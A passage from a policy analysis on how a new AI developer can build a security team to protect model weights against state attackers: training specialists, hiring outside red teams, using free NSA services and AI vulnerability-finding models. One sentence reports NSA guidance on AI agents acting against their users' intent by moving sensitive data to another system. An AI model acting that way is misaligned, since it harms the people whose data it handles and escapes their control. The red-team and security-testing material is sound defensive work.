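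As a start, NSPM-11 gave the War and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until early October 2026 to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting and the sharing of threat intelligence. They are meant to protect America's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", but the memorandum gives no criteria for which companies qualify. If agencies take this phrase to cover only developers that already have a leading model, an entrant would have to choose its first custodians before it could ask the government to check them. If agencies instead admitted companies once they had the funding and computers for a frontier training run, an entrant would get this help while it was still hiring.

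## Training new specialists

An entrant that cannot hire ten state-level specialists may be able to fill some of those positions by training its own staff. It has already vetted these people, and they know its systems. But they need someone to teach them, and parts of the job are hard to learn without having defended against a capable state.

### What courses can and cannot teach

Courses work best where students can check their own answers. Someone learning vulnerability research can take an old program with a known flaw, write code to exploit it, and see whether it works. Hardware engineers can practise auditing the code inside a network card, and cloud engineers can learn how a cluster of AI chips stores and moves model weights. A good engineer can learn much of this in months from books, contests and practice machines.

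Recognising a state attacker is harder to teach because often nobody knows the right answer. An administrator's account might copy a few hundred megabytes at three in the morning, twice in six weeks. This could be a backup, an engineer working late, or a hacker who has studied the backup schedule. Published case studies help, but they cover only operations that somebody detected and chose to describe.

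Exercises provide some of the training that new specialists need. *Israel* (Cohen and Freilich, 2024), a study of the country's rise as a cyber power, describes a military course in which trainees defend a model city with railways, a stock market and a nuclear reactor against simulated attacks, and see the consequences when they fail. This teaches them to react quickly, but they know that an attack is coming, whereas a real intelligence service may do nothing for months after it breaks in.

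Trainees can gain experience with real state attackers in a government cyber unit, at an incident-response firm or on a threat-intelligence team like those at Google and Microsoft. Google can move a promising engineer onto its own team for a year. A new developer would have to negotiate a secondment with another company or wait for a state to attack its own network, and it might not detect the attack. Google has this advantage because it defends customers, so a large AI company without that business has less of it.

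### How long the main routes take

The figures below come from the US National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), Cohen and Freilich, and the Department of War's *Cyber Apprenticeship Program* page.

| Route | Length | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| US CyberCorps scholarship | Up to 3 years of study, then equal time in government | About 220 graduates, averaged since 2001 |
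| US military "on-net operator" training | 1 to nearly 3 years, after training for a military trade | Not published |
| Israeli military course in offensive operations | Usually 20 weeks, then service in a unit | 500 to 600 |
| Israel's Talpiot programme | At least 9 years, including degrees and research | Not published |
| Pentagon cyber apprenticeship | 12 months | Not published |

CyberCorps produces competent beginners. In NSF's evaluation, 72 per cent of supervisors rated its graduates above colleagues in similar jobs, and about 14 per cent of graduates who had recently finished their service had needed remedial training. But few take jobs where they would learn about state hacking operations first-hand. Of the 5,341 graduates up to October 2025, 846 took jobs at the NSA and 73 at the CIA. Together that is fewer than 40 a year, and some of those jobs will have had nothing to do with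 hacking.

In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards under a version of the programme expanded to cover the security of AI systems. They went to 14 colleges and universities, according to MeriTalk. A student who takes a two-year scholarship this autumn will finish the required service in about 2030, so the new programme cannot help a company that needs its team within 24 months.

Military training is closer to what the entrant wants. On-net operators work by hand inside an opponent's network, and officials told GAO that preparing one costs between $220,000 and $500,000. An Air Force officer may spend about three years in training, even though the US military has real operations for people to join. The officer then owes three years of service, so someone who starts today would reach the job market in about six years.

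Conscription gives Israel's military first choice of each year's school-leavers. Unit 8200 reportedly has as many as 10,000 personnel. Cohen and Freilich estimate that between a few hundred and about 1,000 top cyber experts leave the Israeli military each year. If most of them had hands-on experience, Israel alone could supply the 800 people a year assumed for the whole world in the middle estimate, and that estimate would be too low. But Cohen and Freilich's figure probably includes many programmers and researchers who never ran an operation, and most leavers join Israeli companies or universities.

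Many of the best also prefer to start their own companies. About 100 veterans of Unit 81, a secret technology unit, founded 50 start-ups in about a decade, with a combined value of more than $10 billion. An entrant can copy some of the selection methods, even without conscription. A former commander of Unit 81 said that it gave candidates a complex problem and watched how they approached it, rather than asking them to write code.

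### Learning inside the AI industry

The training that AI companies and their funders offer is newer and less formal. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, recalled that Anthropic's security team had two part-time people in 2022. By the time of the talk it had a few dozen, and its head, Jason Clinton, had run a reading group to train security engineers. A young company can evidently build a team quickly, but two years is too short to have trained most of those people from scratch, so Anthropic must have hired many who already had relevant skills.

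Other schemes help experienced people change fields. Chaver recommends Heron, an organisation that advises on careers in information security, and says Coefficient Giving pays for some people to make the move. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked an open collection of AI security tools, guidance and teaching material first for cost-effectiveness. These schemes should help a bank's security engineer learn how AI companies work, but they are less useful to an engineer who knows AI systems and needs to learn how spies behave.

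The SL5 Task Force may help train new specialists. Thiergart and colleagues describe a technical group of 100 people that includes engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data-centre operators. An engineer from a new developer who took part would hear how people with government experience criticise a design, even if those people could not explain all their reasons.

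### How fast a small team can grow

An entrant with two state-level specialists could have each train two people every two years, and have the graduates do the same. The number of specialists would triple every two years, from two to six to 18. If trainees finish at different times, the company reaches the ten that RAND's SL4 benchmark requires after about three years.

| Number of specialists | Start | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
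|---|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates stay and teach at once | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| All stay, but work for two years before teaching | 2 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Half of each class leaves on graduating | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Every graduate leaves | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When a company loses graduates, it also loses the people they would have taught. If half of each class leaves, the team after six years is less than a third of the size it would otherwise have been. If the rest also wait two years before they teach, the team takes six years to reach ten people.

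None of these teams is ready within 24 months. To have at least ten specialists by then, the entrant must start with four if every graduate stays, or five if half of them leave. Training can therefore roughly halve the number of specialists the entrant has to hire, but the entrant must still hire the first few.

Two trainees per teacher seems a realistic load. A Department of Defense funding plan for a cyber apprenticeship has ten mentors for 20 apprentices. But if each trainee needs a fifth of a teacher's week, the entrant's first two specialists, with four trainees between them, have the equivalent of 1.2 people left for defence work in the months when the company is choosing its data centre and suppliers.

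The model's weakest assumption is that two years of mentoring turns an engineer into a state-level specialist. Some fields, such as vulnerability research, may take less time because the trainee can practise every day. Counterintelligence could take much longer at a company that sees only one suspicious approach a year.

### Why companies train too few people

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more valuable to many employers, from specific training, which is useful to only one. An employer that pays for general training cannot recover the money, because it must then pay the worker's new market wage or lose the worker to a rival. Becker concluded that workers would have to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learned. Companies will therefore train too few people if workers cannot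 or will not pay.

Most of what specialists in defending against foreign intelligence services know is useful at other companies, because the same services attack many of them. Suppose a new developer spends $250,000 over two years on training an engineer who earns $300,000, and rivals will then pay that engineer $400,000. To recover its money during the training, the developer would have to cut the engineer's salary to $175,000. The engineer would make up the loss within two and a half years of finishing, but could avoid the risk by taking another $300,000 job instead.

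Beginners are more willing than senior engineers to accept low pay because they give up much less income. The Pentagon's cyber apprenticeship has an annual salary of $22,584, according to DefenseScoop. The Department of War (2026) nevertheless reported more than 70,000 inquiries, and the programme stopped taking applications early after more than 15,000 people had applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*).

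Becker's argument is weaker where rivals cannot tell how good a trainee is. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) that employers pay for some general training in such cases because other companies hesitate to offer workers their full value. Secrecy could help the entrant, since a specialist's best work may never become public. But the field is small, and a rival can ask a former colleague how good the specialist is.

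Governments lose trained staff too. US Army officials told GAO that officers had at times completed a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left soon afterwards. In 2019 the security company SentinelOne put up a recruitment billboard opposite the base of Israel's Unit 8200. According to the book chapter *Unit 8200*, it read "We normally hunt attackers. Now we're hunting talents", and the unit's commander wrote to his soldiers to condemn the billboard.

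### Ways to share or recover the cost

Armed forces can require trainees to stay. The US Navy and Air Force require three years of service after on-net operator training, which GAO found was enough for about one full assignment. In 2022 the Marine Corps had no service requirement for the course. The Army had a general requirement that would have kept officers for about 1.9 years, but it was hard to apply because the regulations did not list the course.

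A company in California has fewer options because, since January 2026, state law has banned most contracts that make departing employees repay their training costs, with exceptions such as approved apprenticeships. The entrant can still reward people for staying. A bonus of $100,000 a year for the first three years after training would match the rival's offer in the example above, but would not recover the $250,000. Shares earned over several years may be cheaper if the company is growing.

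Several entrants could also split the cost of a course, so that a member that lost a graduate to another member would have paid only part of it. However, US competition law generally forbids companies to agree not to hire each other's staff, and incumbents outside the group could recruit the graduates without paying for the course.

Public funding avoids this problem, because the country benefits whichever domestic company employs the graduate. But programmes that require graduates to work for the government depend on it having jobs to offer. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports that CISA cancelled its 2026 internships for CyberCorps students, after telling applicants in February that it would have 100 places. It also reports that some students had already lost job offers because of hiring freezes, and that those who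 find no government post may have to repay hundreds of thousands of dollars. The government planned to give the growing number of unplaced graduates more time to find a qualifying job. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has urged the government to make hiring more certain and to work harder at keeping these graduates.

The Defense Department has a similar scheme, which costs more than $100,000 a year per scholarship. A 2025 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office warned that a hiring freeze would send most of the scheme's graduates to private industry. The entrant would then have more beginners to choose from now, but fewer specialists able to defend against foreign intelligence services in five years.

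Israel's military instead shares some of its cyber staff with industry. Cohen and Freilich describe arrangements that let them work at private companies for a time and then return, or serve part-time while holding another job. A new developer could get staff with current experience this way, but it should think carefully before giving someone who still serves a foreign military access to its model weights.

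### Experienced engineers or beginners

The entrant should train experienced engineers for its first security team. If an engineer earning $300,000 a year needs two years of training and a beginner earning $150,000 needs five, the engineer will cost $600,000 in salary over that time and the beginner $750,000. The engineer can also do useful security work from the first week. AI tools may shorten the beginner's training, but probably not by three years.

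The best candidates are people whose current work resembles the new job. A detection engineer could learn to lead investigations of state hackers, and a chip engineer could learn how an intelligence service might tamper with a delivery. A former fraud investigator who is good at interviewing people may suit counterintelligence better than a brilliant programmer.

Hiring beginners makes sense once the company has enough people to teach them. An entrant that trains only its best engineers will also leave some of its 90 general posts unfilled, and graduates of a programme like CyberCorps could take some of these. Hiring a few beginners each year is worthwhile for a company that expects to stay at the frontier for ten years, but not for one that may run out of money in three.

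### Judging whether a trainee is ready

US Cyber Command qualifies people for a particular job, such as on-net operator, rather than for cyber work in general. A new AI developer could do the same, because someone ready to lead an investigation into stolen passwords may not be ready to judge whether a supplier's technician is working for a foreign state.

One simple test is to have the trainee write down a judgement on each alarm before seeing the mentor's. The company should score this by how many alarms worth investigating the trainee picks out and how many harmless ones the trainee flags, rather than by overall agreement with the mentor. If ten of 200 alarms deserve an investigation, a trainee who dismisses all 200 will agree with the mentor 95 per cent of the time but miss all ten.

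The entrant can then test the trainee with an unannounced mock attack. Former state hackers from outside the company could spend three months trying to copy a dummy file the size of the model weights, while only the security chief and a few others know about the test. Outsiders should design and mark it, because a mentor who has never seen a technique will not teach it or notice that the trainee has missed it.

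Passing would show skill, but it would not give trainees the hands-on experience of state operations that RAND's benchmark specifies. The entrant should not count them toward its ten until they have worked on a real case, ideally leading the investigation themselves, with the mentor stepping in only to prevent a serious mistake.

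## Buying the expertise from outside

An entrant can get some of the experience its trainees still lack from outside. Security firms employ former government hackers and investigators, and the US government helps defend some companies for free. Neither can take over the whole job, because RAND's benchmarks bar outsiders from the most important systems.

### What an outside firm may do

A managed security service is an outside firm that monitors, tests or defends a client's systems. At SL2, RAND allows such a firm to supply the whole team that responds to alarms around the clock. At SL3, no outside service may access the model weights, and any supplier that could reach other sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. At SL4, third parties also may not enter the "protected setup", the separate machines or data centre that hold the weights.

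The conditions in this table partly follow from those rules and are partly a matter of judgement.

| Task | Can an outside firm do it at SL4? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Watch office laptops and email at night | Yes | Logs from the protected setup stay in-house |
| Respond to a break-in | Mostly | The developer's own staff handle the protected setup |
| Search for hidden intruders | Mostly | The developer reviews any outside software that runs near the weights |
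| Attack the defences as a test | Yes, and RAND requires it | Testers stop before the real weights |
| Research candidates' backgrounds | Yes | The developer makes the decision |
| Repair the machines that hold the weights | No | |
| Veto a launch or a supplier | No | |

Outsourcing one night desk saves an entrant about five posts, but these are mostly for general engineers, whom it could hire anyway. Outsourcing security testing and the search for intruders saves more of the scarce specialists, because a company needs that work done for only part of the year.

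Read literally, the SL4 ban keeps out a chip maker's repair technician, so the entrant's own staff would have to learn to replace faulty parts. RAND thinks a "boutique" cloud service might be able to provide SL4 storage, although the firm running it would be a third party. The developer would presumably have to vet that firm's staff as strictly as its own.

The ban also conflicts with the rules on red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. SL3 calls for an elite outside team with generous funding, the developer's designs and code, and an employee's log-in details. At SL4 the team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND does not explain how these testers can work without entering the protected setup.

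One solution is for the outsiders to attack everything up to the boundary, show that they could cross it, and stop. The developer's own staff then start from the server inside and try to smuggle data out. Another solution is to build a copy of the setup, with random numbers in place of the weights, and have the outsiders attack that. The copy may lack the mistake that makes the original vulnerable, such as a maintenance cable that somebody forgot to remove, so a careful company would use both methods.

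### How far sharing stretches a small pool

A six-person red team that spends eight weeks with each client can serve six clients in 48 weeks, which works out to one full-time specialist per client. To have the same range of skills in-house, the six companies would need 36 people, most of whom would have no red-team work for ten months of the year.

The saving shrinks quickly if clients want more of the team's time.

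| Testing per client | Clients per team | Specialists used per client |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, once a year | 6 | 1 |
| Eight weeks, twice a year | 3 | 2 |
| Eight weeks, every quarter | 1.5 | 4 |
| All year | 1 | 6 |

The bottom rows are plausible. IFP wants quarterly exercises for the most important AI systems, and Gekker and colleagues think nearly continuous testing may be worth more than occasional visits. They point to the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Retesting also takes time, because somebody has to check that repairs work once they are made. Gekker and colleagues give example repair deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones.

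RAND's SL4 benchmark includes outside testers as well as ten state-level specialists on the developer's own team, so a new entrant that hires testers must still find its own ten specialists. Ten developers would need 100 specialists on their own teams, plus about ten more if they shared red teams for yearly tests. If each developer kept a separate six-person red team instead, the total would be 160. Under the middle estimate of 240 suitable people, sharing would reduce demand from 67 to 46 per cent of the pool.

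Testers can also save time by skipping steps. Finding a zero-day could take a researcher with rare skills months, so Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the red team the network access it would have provided, along with an insider's credentials and entry to the building. The test then measures how far an intruder could get, but not how hard it would be to get in. In a variant called purple-teaming, the attackers and defenders work side by side and the defenders see each technique as it happens, which would suit an entrant with trainees.

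Sharing specialists works less well in emergencies. If each of six clients has a 10 per cent chance of a serious break-in in a given month, and the break-ins are independent, two or more clients will need help in the same month about 11 per cent of the time, which a supplier can handle. But state attackers may use one zero-day against every company that runs the same software. All six clients could then need help on the same day, and a supplier with six specialists might send one to each client or all six to the largest. Before it signs, the entrant should check which of these the contract allows.

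Suppliers also recruit from the same pool as their clients. If a supplier hires two of the entrant's specialists and then sells the entrant eight weeks of their time a year, the number of specialists has not increased. Incumbents can also hire a supplier's best people, much as Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI.

### Four suppliers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is the most specialised of the four. It sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier developers and governments. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on Irregular's website, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report that set out the five Security Levels. He should therefore understand what meeting the levels involves, but he also has a commercial interest in companies adopting them, because they require elite outside testers from SL3 upwards.

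The same question arises over *AI Security Priorities*, which three Irregular employees co-wrote. They disclose that its recommendations could "expand the market for services that Irregular provides", that two of them are co-founders with shares in the company, and that Irregular researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The experts consulted for the paper ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness.

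The advice is still worth considering. Reviewers with no financial interest in the affected organisations read the disclosure and checked the methods for bias. Gekker and colleagues also argue that government red teams may do better work than commercial ones because they can draw on secret intelligence, an argument that does not promote Irregular's business. The case for some outside testing is strong because a team that designed a defence tends to overlook its own mistakes. The disclosed interest matters more when the entrant decides how much testing to buy and from whom.

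In its 2013 report *APT1*, the incident-response firm Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai, with enough technical detail for others to check the evidence. But Google owns Mandiant, so an entrant that calls the firm in a crisis reveals its weaknesses to a competitor's subsidiary. A contract can forbid Mandiant from sharing what it learns, but the entrant would find it hard to check whether Mandiant complied.

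CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion, and a service in which its staff search for intruders. Its 2014 report *Putter Panda* linked another Chinese military unit to spying on satellite and aerospace companies. RAND names both CrowdStrike and Mandiant as firms that could carry out the continuing checks for hidden intruders that SL4 requires on every device with access. This kind of software has very wide powers over the computers it runs on. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and an attacker who controlled such an update could do far worse.

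Strider researches people and organisations rather than networks. It searches public records, many in foreign languages, for links to foreign governments. Its 2022 report *The Los Alamos Club* identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and later returned to China to do research. Such records can show that a candidate once held a grant from a military university, but not where the candidate's loyalties lie. The entrant should treat a match as a reason to interview the candidate, especially because the method will mainly flag people with foreign careers. California's disclosure rules for background reports may also apply.

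Suppliers usually negotiate prices for this work privately. Gekker and colleagues say only that commercial red-teaming against all but the strongest attackers is generally available and often expensive. A test by six people over eight weeks takes 48 weeks of work, or about one working year. If they were paid at the same rate as OpenAI's best-paid infrastructure engineers, and the supplier charged double their pay to cover its costs and profit, one test would cost roughly $890,000. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford that, so it is more likely to have trouble finding an available supplier than paying for one.

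Many incident-response firms offer a retainer, a contract under which the client pays in advance for the right to call on the firm for help. The most important term is the response time. A promise of named people on site within 24 hours is worth paying for, but a client promised only "best efforts" may have to wait. The entrant should also ask how many other clients hold the same promise.

### Free help from the government

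The most accessible American help comes from the NSA. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four free services for the "defense industrial base", the companies that supply the US military:

- A filter for the system that turns website names into network addresses. It blocks connections to names the agency associates with attackers.
- A search for weak points in whatever the company exposes to the internet, with a ranked list of repairs.
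- A private channel through which the agency shares unpublished intelligence about threats and answers questions.
- Automated attacks on the company's internal network, which small businesses can run themselves.

A company qualifies if it has an active contract with the Department of War, even as a subcontractor, or access to the department's non-public information. The NSA lists no security clearance among the requirements, and enrolment can take less than 30 minutes. The entrant might need 11 months before its first managers can do classified work, but a small unclassified subcontract could bring in useful warnings long before then.

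The drawbacks are modest. The NSA receives data on which domain names the company's computers look up, and its analysts use this to study how states attack contractors. A developer may not want a spy agency to have that record. The developer doesn't have to report break-ins to the NSA centre that runs the services, although its military contract may require it to report them elsewhere. The NSA also warns that signing a military contract makes a company an attractive target, but a frontier developer is probably one already.

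These services would mostly protect the entrant's offices. The name filter cannot stop an attacker who uses a new address not yet linked to a state, and at SL4 the machines that hold the weights should not be looking up internet names. JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, lists "adversary emulation" among the Pentagon's free services for contractors, but this consists of network mapping, scans for known flaws and simulated phishing emails, none of which comes close to imitating a foreign intelligence service.

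The NSA also has a centre for AI security. When it launched in 2023, the agency's director promised that it would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. The agency now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the centre accordingly. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The centre works with other companies too, but a start-up with no government customers is not obviously part of its main audience.

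In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, which anyone can use. Its ten practices deal with AI agents that act in ways their users didn't intend, such as by moving sensitive data to another system. The practices don't address spying, but a team that can notice an agent copying files should also be better at noticing a human intruder.

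The NSA statement that Lotz reported in December 2026 is good evidence that large developers have a relationship with the agency. But a new developer cannot use it to plan, because the NSA did not name the AI companies it is helping to defend, or say what help they receive or who may ask for it.

The agency may also want something in return. The statement followed reports that it was considering restrictions on AI research into code-breaking. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026), says the restrictions could include requiring security clearances for sensitive work and giving the NSA a first look at any significant findings. An entrant would then be taking security help from an agency that had a say in its research. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA also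 has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. Joining the programme might at least give a newcomer a contact at the agency.

CISA would be a more natural partner for a company without military contracts, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency has shrunk and is not on the White House's new AI security task force. Government help is easier to qualify for in Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, offers free warnings of suspected break-ins to any British organisation with its own internet address or domain name.

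The most valuable government service would be realistic test attacks, which are not yet a regular programme. IFP proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days, break-ins and deception of staff. No company sells such tests. But the proposal covers "strategically important" systems, so an entrant might not qualify until it had finished its first strong model, and by then incumbents would have had several rounds of practice.

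### When the supplier is the way in

Hiring an outside security firm gives attackers another route into a new developer. RAND cites a report that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, reached the plant through its suppliers. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers infected companies whose staff worked there.

Security firms can be hacked too. In December 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, announced that state hackers had broken in and stolen the tools its red teams used to test clients. The hackers had got in through an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 organisations had installed the same update. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye discovered the break-in when its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Government agencies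 with the same software had missed the campaign for months, so the case also supports hiring people with FireEye's skills.

A red team's final report is particularly dangerous because it describes how to break in. A supplier with six AI clients may hold six such reports, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to attack the supplier than any of its clients. RAND's rule that suppliers must match the developer's security is meant to prevent this. But a firm of 15 excellent hackers is unlikely to have night guards or an insider-risk office, so the rule could exclude some of the best testers. The entrant can avoid this problem by having the testers work in its offices, on its computers, and leave all their notes there.

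Dependence on an outside monitoring firm is a slower risk. After three years, the entrant may have nobody who knows what normal traffic on its network looks like. The entrant should keep its own copy of the logs and the alarm rules, and have one employee take part in every investigation.

### Telling skill from marketing

Many firms advertise experience of state attackers, and much of the relevant work is secret. Britain has dealt with this problem for its banks through a scheme called CBEST, in which banks choose accredited suppliers and the testers imitate attackers that intelligence research suggests are likely. AI developers have no equivalent, so an entrant has to examine suppliers itself. Six checks would catch most of the weak ones:

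- **The people.** Ask who will do the work and what they have done with their own hands, then write their names into the contract. A famous report from 2013 proves little if its authors have left.
- **The limits.** Ask what the firm cannot do. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states, so a firm that claims to do so is either mistaken or exaggerating.
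- **A past report.** Ask for one with the client's details removed. A good one follows an attack from the first deceived employee to the target. A poor one lists software that needs updating.
- **A trial.** Hide five traces of an imaginary intruder in a copy of an office network, two copied from published attacks and three invented. A firm that finds only the first two is probably matching known patterns.
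- **Its own security.** Ask where it keeps clients' reports, who can read them and how it would tell clients about a break-in.
- **Its independence.** A firm that designed the defences should not test them. Gekker and colleagues compare this with US financial law, which restricts auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit.

The last check is hard to satisfy because the market may have only a handful of qualified suppliers. An entrant needs three of them if one firm advises, another tests and the tester changes every two years.

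The trial also needs someone to invent the three new traces and judge the results. A company without a state-level specialist could pay an independent one to do this for a week. But when the red team's report arrived, the company would still have nobody to decide which of 40 findings a foreign intelligence service would use first. An entrant therefore needs at least one specialist of its own before it can make good use of outside ones.

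## Using AI to need fewer specialists

AI systems can now do much of the work of reading code, logs and settings, which could let a new developer do without many of its 90 general security posts. They are much less able to replace the ten specialists who defend against foreign intelligence services. The strongest security models also come from the incumbents the developer wants to compete with.

### What AI can take over

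Finding flaws in code is the best-documented use of AI here. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to search their own software for flaws. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. People, mostly from six outside security firms, then checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them.

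Fixing the flaws went more slowly. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Using such a model helps an entrant that struggles to hire vulnerability researchers, who are rare. The entrant needs less of their time and more from general engineers, who check the flaws the model finds and fix them.

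Results elsewhere vary. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with five to ten in a normal month. About 30 per cent of the models' findings were false alarms. In Curl, a widely used and well-tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity. Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI models or security products, and they measure the number of flaws found rather than hours of work saved.

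Getting good results also takes some engineering. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet company searched more than 50 of its own code repositories for flaws. A single AI agent covered very little of the code, so Cloudflare's engineers had one agent map the code and about 50 others search at once, each for one kind of flaw in one place. A separate agent tried to disprove each finding, and another checked whether an outsider could reach the flaw. When the model wrote repairs, a few fixed the flaw but broke something else. Good general engineers can build a system like this without experience of state attackers.

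There is less evidence on using AI to sort security alerts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* recommends the company's ordinary models for this, as well as for reviewing code and patching known flaws. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) also suggests using AI to write detection rules for new kinds of attack. Neither source gives trial results, and Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers. AI could still greatly reduce the number of specialists needed, since staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people. But someone has to be on duty overnight to decide whether to disconnect a server.

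The best evidence on AI's ability to review configurations comes from simulated attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, on an imitation company network. The network's designers gave it stronger defences than their earlier networks and did not deliberately plant a way in. Two OpenAI models found a way through in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. A defender could run the same search on its own network and close the routes it finds.

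Meserole also suggests using AI to rewrite old software in "memory-safe" programming languages, which rule out some common flaws before a program runs. This helps an incumbent with years of old code more than an entrant, which can write its own programs in such a language from the start. The entrant will still depend on operating systems and other software written by others.

### Work that still needs people

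An AI system may detect that a researcher downloaded 300 files at midnight in the same week that a supplier's technician visited. But judging whether a foreign intelligence service is involved requires some idea of what that service wants and how long it will wait. Much of the relevant experience is secret, so an AI model is unlikely to have learned it from published text.

If the company decides to question the researcher, a model can compare travel records and prepare questions. The interview depends on trust, particularly if the researcher is afraid to admit that a relative has been threatened. Searches of buildings and hardware need people too. A code scanner would not have found the recorder behind the television at OpenAI, and someone has to unbox a network card and X-ray it.

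Nor can AI give the security team the authority to overrule the head of product, however well a model argues for delaying a launch.

Experienced staff also get more out of the tools. The companies in the Axios report found that models worked best alongside security researchers who could direct the search and recognise false alarms. An incumbent with 50 specialists may therefore gain more from the same model than an entrant with two.

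### Access to the strongest models

A developer can use a new model for its own defence before giving anyone else access. Anthropic's launch announcement for *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among the first partners, so several of a new entrant's largest competitors also had early access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments to the project, after weeks of lobbying by those left out.

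Smaller companies have since gained access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have the successor model scan its code, but could not query the model directly. This came about four and a half months after the first partners started. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of direct access, all including its Mythos models.

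| Anthropic's tier | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing defensive work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and companies' own red teams; up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

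The first tier covers most of what the entrant needs. The second is harder for a young company to enter because its red team must show proof of an established security programme. This can be a recognised security certificate or audit, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws and is at least a year old. A start-up might spend months obtaining the kind of document a large company already has. Meanwhile, it could hire an outside testing firm that has its own approval.

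OpenAI also restricts access to its cybersecurity models. It first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). In December it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber for eligible customers but gave no date for general release, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (凤凰网, 2026).

Even with approval, the entrant's main problem with these models is that they run on other companies' computers. The entrant would be sending a competitor details of its own weaknesses, and Anthropic normally keeps data from users of its programme to watch for misuse. If RAND's SL4 rule against third parties in the protected setup applies to hosted models, the entrant cannot use them on the machines that hold its weights. An incumbent can run its own best model on the machines that hold its own weights.

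An entrant could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months for that model's predecessor, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again.

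A six-month lag behind the newest models probably doesn't matter for sorting routine alerts. It matters more for finding flaws, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the entrant's model missed. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had completed the simulated attack on the much better defended network.

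Some experts think access to the newest models matters less than this suggests. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, while Mythos Preview found one. When Cloudflare tried other models on its code, they found many of the same flaws but usually failed to combine them into a working attack. Defenders can often repair a flaw without a working attack, though having one helps show which repairs are urgent.

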